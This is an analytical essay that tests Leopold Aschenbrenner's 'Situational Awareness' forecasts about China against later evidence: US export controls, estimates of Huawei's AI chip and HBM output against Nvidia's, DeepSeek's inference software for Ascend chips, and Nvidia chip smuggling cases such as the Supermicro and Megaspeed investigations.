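# The assumption that China is the only near-peer rival in the race to AGI

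## What Situational Awareness claimed about China in 2024

*Situational Awareness* is a series of essays about the future of artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, released on June 4, 2024. At OpenAI he had worked on the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than their makers. The series has five chapters and runs to 165 pages, according to Axios in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Its central forecast is that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could plausibly arrive by 2027. By AGI he means AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, including AI research. Such AI would then improve AI far faster than people can, which he calls an intelligence explosion, and produce superintelligence, meaning systems well beyond any human. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions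 of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

Talk of an AI race with China predates *Situational Awareness*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how American technology and defence circles seized on a 2017 Chinese government plan for world leadership in AI by 2030. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Aschenbrenner added an explanation of how China could catch up and even win, with figures and a few dates. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run and protect a national programme, credits him with bringing the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence from Silicon Valley into the mainstream.

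*Situational Awareness* discusses China mostly in two chapters. "The Free World Must Prevail" covers the race itself, and "Lock Down the Labs" argues that American developers do a poor job of guarding what they know.

### Compute, weights, secrets and export controls

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, mainly Nvidia's. Training produces the model weights, a large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that get more capability out of the same compute, such as a better model architecture. An employee can take such a method out of the company by remembering it, whereas a thief has to copy weights from a server.

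The US government has tried to slow China's progress in AI mainly by restricting its access to compute. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both, so the company sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800 instead, which kept the computing speed that matters for AI but had slower links. In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test and set new thresholds for total performance and for performance per unit of chip area. The new rules also covered the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed the H20, with much less computing power, to stay below the thresholds.

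The 2022 rules also covered machines for making advanced chips. The best of these print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government had never licensed their export to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, still reached the 7 nm process with older machines. Labels such as "7 nm" refer to generations of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean denser, more efficient chips. By mid-2024, TSMC in Taiwan was producing at 3 nm. SMIC used its 7 nm process to make Huawei's Ascend 910B, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. Aschenbrenner put its performance near that of Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. The 910B also needed imported high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI processor, which US rules did not yet cover.

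Situational Awareness rated Chinese models as at best equal to those of second-tier American labs. Yi-Large, from the Beijing company 01.AI, had reached GPT-4's class on LMSYS, a site where users vote between rival answers, but only more than a year after GPT-4's release. The architecture of an earlier model, Yi-34B, was essentially Meta's Llama 2 with a few lines of code changed. A footnote on Chinese dependence on American open-source work added that the code for Alibaba's Qwen models often cited Mistral, though Mistral is French. The chapter concluded that Chinese labs could certainly train large models but did not seem to have driven any of the key breakthroughs of recent years. It does not mention DeepSeek, whose later releases did most to cast doubt on that judgement.

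### Why a small lead matters

*Situational Awareness* starts its argument with the military advantage that a lead in superintelligence would give. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. An American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military technology into less than a decade. Each year of lead would then equal more than ten years of technological progress, so a country two or three years ahead would have roughly the advantage over its rival that the coalition had over Iraq. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks a lead of months could be decisive, because months might separate human-level systems from far more capable ones. He suggests that the leader could find and destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before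 the opponent could launch them.

This argument depends on AI compressing decades of technological progress into a few years. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow progress down. Weapons also need factories and testing as well as research. He replies that robots would automate the factories too, so his forecast about weapons depends on another forecast about robots.

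*Situational Awareness* also argues that a narrow lead is dangerous for the country that holds it, even if its rival never catches up. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe, but with only two months it would have to keep racing.

### The path to catching up

Situational Awareness argues that China starts behind but has a clear way forward, which is to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". TSMC made Nvidia's A100 on a 7 nm process, so that process is good enough for serious AI work. The paper estimates that Chinese chips would cost two to three times as much for the same performance, but a determined state could pay. Electricity then becomes the limit on the largest training clusters, and the paper expects a trillion-dollar cluster to need about 100 gigawatts. Over the previous decade, China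 had added roughly as much generating capacity as the entire United States has, while American capacity stayed flat and new projects waited on permits and environmental reviews.

Power can be the limit only if chips are plentiful, though, and Aschenbrenner called the quantity that SMIC could produce a "critical open question". His partial answer was that China could still import other kinds of chip and so use its whole 7 nm output for AI. Even then, that output would limit how many AI chips China could make, and spare power would be of little use without enough of them.

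Aschenbrenner's case relies more on algorithms than on compute. He estimates that better methods improve the efficiency of compute by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. A two-year lead in methods is then equivalent to a cluster ten times larger, and a four-year lead to one a hundred times larger, which is why he claims that American labs, years ahead by default, could have an edge of 10 to 100 times. If his numbers are right, this lead is a bigger advantage than the one Washington was protecting with export controls, which he thinks raise the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold, about as much as a single year of algorithmic progress.

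In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the labs' algorithmic secrets were close to unguarded. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks or separation between teams, and some discussed their work at San Francisco parties. Google DeepMind, which he considered perhaps the best protected of the labs, placed itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives a developer some chance against the most capable states. He thought stealing algorithmic secrets was probably China's most likely way to stay competitive.

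Aschenbrenner argues that China could use stolen methods, despite the objection that they are of little use without the tacit skill of those who developed them. He divides that skill into two parts. The first is the delicate engineering of a huge training run, which he says Chinese developers had shown they could do. The second is the recipe, including the architecture and the right scaling laws (the rules that relate compute to performance), which he says could be explained in a one-hour call. This is a persuasive reply about theft, but it opens his case to another objection. Engineers who can already run the training and lack only an hour's worth of ideas might find those ideas themselves. Aschenbrenner thought otherwise because of their record up to mid-2024.

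If China stole a model's weights, it would not have to train the model itself. Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4's weights would be of little use to China without the training recipe. He worried most that China would steal a model able to do AI research just before an intelligence explosion. Even from far behind, China could then use copies of the model to develop better AI and start its own intelligence explosion, and it might reach superintelligence first if it took fewer precautions. Compute would matter here too, because the number of copies China could run would depend on its chips.

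The last step in Aschenbrenner's argument is that China's leaders would come to see the importance of AGI. He did not think they had done so by mid-2024, but he expected them to as AI began to automate software engineers and companies reached valuations of $10 trillion. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that telling a story of national rivalry is "performative", in that it makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. If Washington mobilises because it expects Beijing to, and Beijing mobilises in response, the Chinese effort would seem to confirm the forecast that had helped to cause it.

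### The claims in testable form

Taken out of the essays' running argument, the claims about China come to eight.

1. A 7 nm process is enough for the chips that an AGI effort needs. He gives no date.
2. Chinese AI chips cost about two to three times as much as Nvidia's for equivalent performance. This is an estimate for mid-2024.
3. China has "at least a very reasonable chance" of making 7 nm chips at large scale within a few years, which on his timetable means around 2027.
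4. Power, and not the supply of chips, will limit the largest training clusters, and China may well outbuild the United States on them. The 100-gigawatt cluster belongs to the end of the decade.
5. The American edge in algorithms, if the labs protect it, could equal a cluster 10 to 100 times larger within a few years.
6. Key breakthroughs for AGI will leak to the Chinese state in 12 to 24 months, that is, between June 2025 and June 2026.
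7. China could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion and wipe out any American lead. The date moves with AGI itself, which he thought a real possibility in three to four years.
8. The United States should plan for a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He gives no date beyond the moment when Beijing wakes up.

The only claim about China that *Situational Awareness* makes both firmly and with a deadline is that "we will leak" breakthroughs. Elsewhere, it says that labs could still defend their secrets if they locked down very soon. If security improved after June 2024, the absence of a leak might therefore mean that people had heeded the warning. *Situational Awareness* states just as firmly that 7 nm chips are good enough and that chips will not be the binding constraint, but it gives no direct date for either claim.

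Aschenbrenner is more careful about manufacturing. He notes a dispute over SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work. He "wouldn't have high confidence" that China could not equip clusters costing $100 billion or more. This leaves the possibility open but does not predict it, so even poor production figures for 2025 or 2026 would not flatly contradict him. He calls China outbuilding the United States "quite plausible" and says the 10- to 100-fold edge "could easily" come about.

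He also hedges about the Chinese state. "Perhaps the Chinese government will be incompetent", he writes, or perhaps it will see AI as a threat to the Party and stifle it with regulation, though he would not count on either. He is offering a planning assumption. Planning for something with a one-in-five chance of happening can be sensible, so if China made no all-out effort, that alone would not make his advice bad. It would be a reason not to describe events as a race, because a race needs a second government that is trying to win.

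The China chapter never uses the phrase "near-peer", and Aschenbrenner did not think China was one in June 2024. He expected Western labs to stay well ahead by default, but forecast that China would reach parity if Beijing decided to compete, built on the necessary scale and stole what it had not invented. He never argues that no other country could reach parity. That assumption has to be inferred from the essays, which mention Britain as the home of an allied lab, the Gulf states as tempting sites for American clusters, and Russia, Iran and North Korea as possible thieves, but do not present any of them as building its own AGI.

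### How later graders scored the China claims

Several people have since graded the essays against what happened. Their scorecards draw on public reporting, and AI did much of the work on some of them, so they are more useful for showing where the graders disagree than for measuring the essays' accuracy.

*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026), a forum post whose author used Claude for much of the research and drafting, grades eight predictions and gives its only "Wrong" to the forecast that open-source models would fade while proprietary algorithms gave the United States a durable advantage. It cites DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, which were about three to six months behind the best proprietary models, at a fraction of the price. The author would reopen the question if the gap passed 18 months for two generations in a row. The author would also reopen it if the Chinese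 models were proven to owe much of their strength to distillation (training on another model's outputs) and American developers then managed to block the practice. A commenter disputed the grade, arguing that open models were still far behind and that investors were plainly paying for an advantage they believed in. The author accepted that "open source fades" and "the advantage lasts" are separate propositions and that the second might still be unresolved.

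The forecast is also hard to grade because it was conditional. "Lock Down the Labs" predicted that a few American labs would pull far ahead unless they let their secrets leak immediately. A gap of three to six months means they did not pull far ahead, but the forecast allowed for that if their secrets leaked. We therefore can't tell whether Aschenbrenner was wrong without knowing how Chinese developers kept up.

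*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a long assessment on a personal website, concludes that Aschenbrenner foresaw the spread of capability but was wrong about how it would happen. It says China "did not catch up by stealing weights as he predicted" but reproduced the frontier through papers and reverse engineering, on a fraction of the budget. This is unfair in one respect, because Aschenbrenner said that before AGI, algorithmic secrets were the likelier loss and securing the weights did not yet matter much. The verdict also needs more evidence than the papers provide, since a technical paper describes a method without proving where every idea came from. If the verdict is right, it weakens his argument more than a missed date would, because better security at American labs does not stop independent reproduction.

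The AI Prophecy Index (2025), an unsigned ledger with AI-assisted assessments, still listed the leak forecast as open when it last marked the claim in April 2026. The entry reports no public evidence that China had obtained the complete weights of a frontier model. It lists as confirmed a large distillation campaign against Anthropic's Claude and the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing trade secrets. The entry is lenient in two ways. It extends the deadline to "mid-to-late 2026", although 24 months from publication ended in June. It also looks first for stolen weights, when the forecast concerned breakthroughs, which can leak in conversation and leave no trace. But nobody could confirm an undetectable leak either. *America's Superintelligence Project* makes the far more confident claim that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the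 frontier labs. Even if that is true, it is a weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's, because a spy inside a company may still miss the method that matters.

Reviews of the essays' predictions have said least about whether Beijing is racing at all. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) listed an inevitable arms race between the United States and China among the main predictions, and used Claude to check them against evidence up to March 2026. Readers complained that the evaluation gave the China race too little space, and Harris added a section on it. One of them saw no arms race, because Chinese labs were distilling other companies' models, China had no capable domestic chip, and there had been no state-sponsored cyberattack to steal weights. Another thought Chinese companies were much more competitive than in mid-2024, which counted somewhat in Aschenbrenner's favour, but found little sign of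 a national push to scale up AI. This reader pointed out that the Chinese government was discouraging and delaying imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, apparently because it cared more about building up Huawei than about reaching AGI soon.

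## Estimates of how many AI chips China can make

Aschenbrenner left open how many chips SMIC could produce and argued mainly from what they cost. In mid-2024, according to Situational Awareness, a Huawei Ascend 910B sold for about 120,000 yuan, or $17,000, and was about as fast as Nvidia's A100. An H100 was about three times as fast as an A100 and sold for $20,000 to $25,000. At the middle of that range, H100 buyers paid about $7,500 for the performance of one A100, so Huawei's customers paid about 2.3 times as much for the same performance.

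Aschenbrenner then argued that even a far higher production cost would do little harm. Nvidia's margins are so wide that making one of its chips, including memory and packaging, costs less than 20% of the price, and the chips are 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. If we take 20% and 55%, making the chips accounts for 11% of the data centre's cost. Tripling that production cost would make the data centre 22% more expensive, and a tenfold rise would nearly double its cost. Aschenbrenner thought China could bear the tenfold case "without hugely increasing datacenter costs", which is hard to reconcile with his own figures. The calculation also leaves out the extra electricity and networking that a larger number of weaker chips would need, a problem he mentions in a separate note.

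His price estimate has held up fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's newest chip, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

But the price of a chip does not show how many are available. If China spent 55% of the budget for a $100 billion cluster on chips at $20,000 each, it would need 2.75 million chips, nearly two years of Huawei's entire output at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026. On the same assumptions, a trillion-dollar cluster would need 18 years of that output.

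### From wafers to working chips

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a round silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. To estimate output, analysts multiply the number of wafers the factory starts each month by the number of dies per wafer and by the yield, the share of dies that work. They subtract the wafers used for phone processors and other products, and the chips that fail in packaging, the step that joins dies and memory into one device. Outsiders have to guess at most of these numbers.

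A wafer yields fewer working chips when the dies are larger, because fewer fit on it and a larger share have defects. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies from the same production line would. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres. On the same assumption, about 18% of those dies would work, so a standard wafer with room for roughly 80 would give 14 good dies, or seven chips. The Ascend 950 of 2026 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres. Roughly 140 fit on a wafer and 35% would work, enough for about 25 chips. The 70% figure is an assumption, but the example shows how a company could be able to build a powerful chip but not make many of them.

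The smaller dies lower the 950's performance. It does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, and less than the 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reported this drop when Huawei first published its plans. Epoch AI's explanation is that TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, whereas Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the 950.

In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and National Security Council official, estimated how many wafers Huawei would need to match Nvidia's output in 2027, which he put at about 200 million Huawei chips. With a 30% yield, 75% success in packaging and half of all wafers going to Ascend chips, Huawei would need 11 million wafers. TSMC's total production is 17 million a year. With more pessimistic inputs (10%, 50% and 25%), he said China would need to build an entire second TSMC. But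 those inputs cut output per wafer ninefold, so by his method Huawei would need about 99 million wafers, nearly six times TSMC's annual production. China can't match Nvidia by volume in either case. But because reasonable choices of inputs can change the result ninefold, this kind of calculation is a poor guide to how many chips Huawei actually makes.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about SMIC. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this conservative. If 20,000 wafers a month went to the 910C, even the poor yield in the example above would give 3.4 million good dies a year, enough for 1.7 million chips before packaging losses. The report concludes that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end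 of 2025. If that is right, Aschenbrenner's guess that China could make 7 nm chips at large scale within a few years was a good one, at least for the part of the chip that does the computing.

### The estimates for 2025

The US Commerce Department said that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to McGuire. Patel and colleagues thought this was far too low. They counted 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for 2025.

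RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* cites a Bloomberg report that the company aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across all its Ascend models. McGuire pointed out that if 600,000 was double the previous year's figure, Huawei was making about 300,000 in 2025, which is closer to the Commerce Department's number than to SemiAnalysis's. The two camps' estimates of 910C production in 2025 differ by a factor of two or more.

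Estimates may differ partly because they count different chips. An estimate of shipments includes Ascend dies made by TSMC, while an estimate of what Chinese factories can make should leave them out. US rules bar TSMC from making these dies for Huawei, but Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of the dies, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies per chip. They expected the stock to run out by mid-2026.

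Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what China can make by itself. As McGuire noted, if TSMC made more of the dies than people think, both American enforcement and SMIC's production were worse than they looked.

### The memory bottleneck

The gap in US rules that let Huawei import high-bandwidth memory (HBM) closed six months after Situational Awareness came out. On December 2, 2024, the Commerce Department announced controls on advanced HBM and required full compliance by December 31.

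Chinese companies had expected the rule and bought all the HBM they could. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung alone supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. A 910C needs eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

China's own HBM would have to come mainly from CXMT, its largest memory maker. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if memory were unlimited. They predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, and that it would make fewer than one million unless it obtained more foreign HBM.

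That forecast now looks too low, because Huawei found a way to build chips without HBM. A language model first reads the whole prompt, a stage called prefill that takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again, so memory speed matters most in this stage. Huawei made a version of the Ascend 950 for each stage. The 950PR is for prefill and probably uses slower, ordinary memory that CXMT can supply in quantity. The 950DT is for writing answers and has HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models.

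Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by asking how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, from the 2024 stockpile and smuggling in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

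The total is 1.5 million, nearly double the figure for 2025, but only 240,000 of these chips use Chinese HBM. If the 1.07 million 950s each have half the computing power of an H100, they supply about 535,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for the year. The 910Cs supply the rest, about two-fifths, which is more than their share of the chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile used to make them to run out in 2026.

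Some rows of this table have better evidence than others. The 750,000 comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship. Epoch AI estimated smuggling from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung memory distributors that allegedly sold HBM into China, converting the extra revenue into memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but this is a weak check because half of the total is itself a Huawei plan.

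### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the study published on September 24, puts Huawei's Ascend 950 at about one-seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300. Together, the two gaps give Nvidia roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. In H100-equivalents, Nvidia's expected output is 23 million and Huawei's is 880,000, just under 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, that percentage reaches 6%.

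These figures are for theoretical peak speed. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips do worse in practice because CANN, the software that developers use to program Ascends, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI credits Huawei with about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce, so including Cambricon and the others would bring the Chinese total to around 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That total excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle, buy or rent.

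An AGI project needs only enough chips for one developer, not as many as Nvidia sells worldwide, and Beijing could in principle give most of Huawei's output to a single company. McGuire conceded that this might support one real competitor within the Chinese market. He also said that 600,000 Ascend chips, Huawei's reported target at the time, would not fill Colossus 2, a single data centre that Elon Musk was building. Concentrating the chips would help that company, but it would leave the rest of the Chinese economy short of them, and American developers can build several data centres like Colossus 2.

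For later years, Epoch AI modelled what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It used SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, and assumed that Huawei gets 65 to 75% of the output. In this model, Huawei makes about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's nearly 100 million. The figure for 2026 is almost 4%, because Huawei still has foreign memory to use up.

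The reasons for Nvidia's lead over Huawei change between 2026 and 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of memory, so it has nearly 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028, the memory ratio falls to 11 but the ratio of computing per gigabyte rises to 9, so Nvidia still has about 100 times as much. More memory would therefore help Huawei less in 2028 than in 2026.

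The 1% figure comes from a scenario that is probably pessimistic for China, since it leaves out smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR that need no HBM. The 950PR alone adds about 375,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 1.6% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also assumes that CXMT reaches each year's capacity figure at the end of that year, and that it takes five months to go from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip. Together, these two assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four. The study starts from SemiAnalysis's wafer figures, so it does not independently confirm SemiAnalysis's view that memory is the bottleneck.

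Huawei would still be well behind Nvidia even if these estimates were far off. In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and its output rises to about 11% of Nvidia's. In a very optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese factories devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Nvidia would make several times as many even if its production stopped growing in 2028.

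### Huawei's plans for catching up

In September 2026 Huawei presented a faster schedule for its chips. Somala and Bye describe a target of a sevenfold gain in performance over two generations. Better manufacturing at SMIC can't contribute much to this, since without EUV machines SMIC is unlikely to get beyond a process equivalent to 5 nm before the end of the decade. The gains would have to come from larger packages with more silicon and from designs that use less precise numbers, which are faster to compute. Huawei also plans to stack one computing die on top of another from 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Nvidia reportedly plans to do the same in 2028 with denser dies. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will stay about four years behind through 2030.

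Huawei is closer to Nvidia in linking chips together, which Epoch AI considers the area where Huawei is arguably most competitive. Nvidia connects 72 chips in one rack so tightly that they behave almost like a single machine. Huawei already connects 384, and it planned to ship a "SuperPoD" of 8,192 in late 2026. The chip counts are not directly comparable, because every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, while distant chips in a SuperPoD share slower connections. Some models suit that arrangement better than others. With good software, a very large system can partly make up for weaker chips.

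However, linking chips does not increase the number Huawei can make. McGuire assumed that Huawei could link its chips with no loss of performance and still found that it could not make enough of them. The 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill 39 SuperPoDs.

China has the most to gain soon in memory supply, and the latest news is mixed. Two people told Reuters in October 2026 that CXMT was about to start making HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, even though as few as 20% of its chips were usable (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts CXMT's yield at 20 to 30%, against about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix, and says that in tests its memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. It also reports that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected limited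 production within two months. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

Prices suggest that the shortage is real. Huawei and three other Chinese makers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50% in September as memory costs rose, and Chinese companies were paying several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels. The shortage also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that a determined state can pay for more expensive chips, because when memory is scarce, a Chinese company that pays more mostly takes memory from another Chinese company.

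TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes Huawei's own HBM design, which has twice as many data connections in a given area as the chips that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. But a better design would not by itself give Huawei the capacity to manufacture it. Two days earlier, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. This raises some doubt about the 240,000 chips that Epoch AI expected Huawei to build from Chinese HBM in 2026. Either a Chinese supplier is further along than outsiders can see, or more of the memory is foreign than Epoch AI assumed.

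### DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips

The best evidence that Ascends work well in practice came on December 1, 2026, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek, the system was already handling substantial traffic from real users. Over two hours, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens. Half of the users saw the first token within 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second.

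Those speeds depend partly on caching. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) gives more of DeepSeek's figures in *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). The chips were 950DTs, the version with HBM, and DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input from earlier requests. The chips therefore had to process fewer than 3,000 tokens of a typical 98,000-token prompt. Developers commonly use caching, and it doesn't inflate the writing speed, but the 277-millisecond wait would be much longer for a new document of the same length.

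A year earlier, in September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that most of the output of DeepSeek's models still came from Western chips, and that trying to use Huawei's chips had delayed the training of its next model. Epoch AI adds that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Huawei's success in running models does not mean that it has solved the harder problem of training them. A company that serves a model can divide its users among many small groups of chips, so if one group fails, the others carry on. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working on the same calculation for weeks and constantly exchanging results, so a slow connection or software fault in one place can hold up all the rest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the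 West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It treats training on these chips as more expensive rather than impossible, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

DeepSeek's results matter more for Aschenbrenner's scenario in which China steals a model's weights instead of training its own model. With software like DeepSeek's, Huawei's Ascend chips could probably run a stolen model at a useful speed, though engineers would first have to adapt the software to that model. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei would build about 320,000 Ascend 950DT chips in 2026 that could run copies of the model, a quarter of them with smuggled memory.

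## Smuggling cases and the models built on them

Aschenbrenner's argument about Chinese compute concerned chips that China would make itself. His China chapter did not count smuggled Nvidia chips as a way to catch up, an omission that was somewhat excusable in June 2024. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had judged in late 2023 that few chips were getting through, though it expected larger schemes to follow. The first big newspaper investigations appeared in July and August 2024. Since then, the known cases have grown from suitcases of chips to warehouses of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed attempt to add them up, estimates that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equals about three-quarters of what Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

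### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with diverting servers from an American manufacturer to China. The prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but it is widely believed to be Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Supermicro has since cut ties with all three men. One of them, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded the company and sat on its board.

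The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming they were for its own use. The servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had a shipping firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. Fortune (2026) found in the indictment that the buyer ranked 11th among Supermicro's customers in fiscal 2024, with purchases of $99.7 million, so nearly all of the $2.5 billion came later.

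That figure is the value of the servers the company bought. Prosecutors allege that most of them ended up in China, which would mean at least $1.25 billion worth. The only period for which they give a figure is late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth reached China.

To get through inspections, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. Security cameras filmed two men loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies. One was Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". On October 8, 2026, he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*,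 2026). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

One participant has admitted that the scheme existed, but his plea does not establish how many servers reached China, which is the number the estimates depend on.

### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

The evidence about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg found that between 2023 and November 2025 Megaspeed imported hardware containing at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, at a cost of at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it counted about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, but could also be in storage or in buildings that Nvidia didn't visit.

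Nvidia first told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. In December 2025 it said that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg learned a year later that Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia's inspectors worked from a list based on that count, they could have found every chip on it and still missed 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited also told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware.

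Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Malaysian trade records show the company importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company has announced an audit of its inventory, and that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers. The audit may narrow the estimates below more than any statistical model does.

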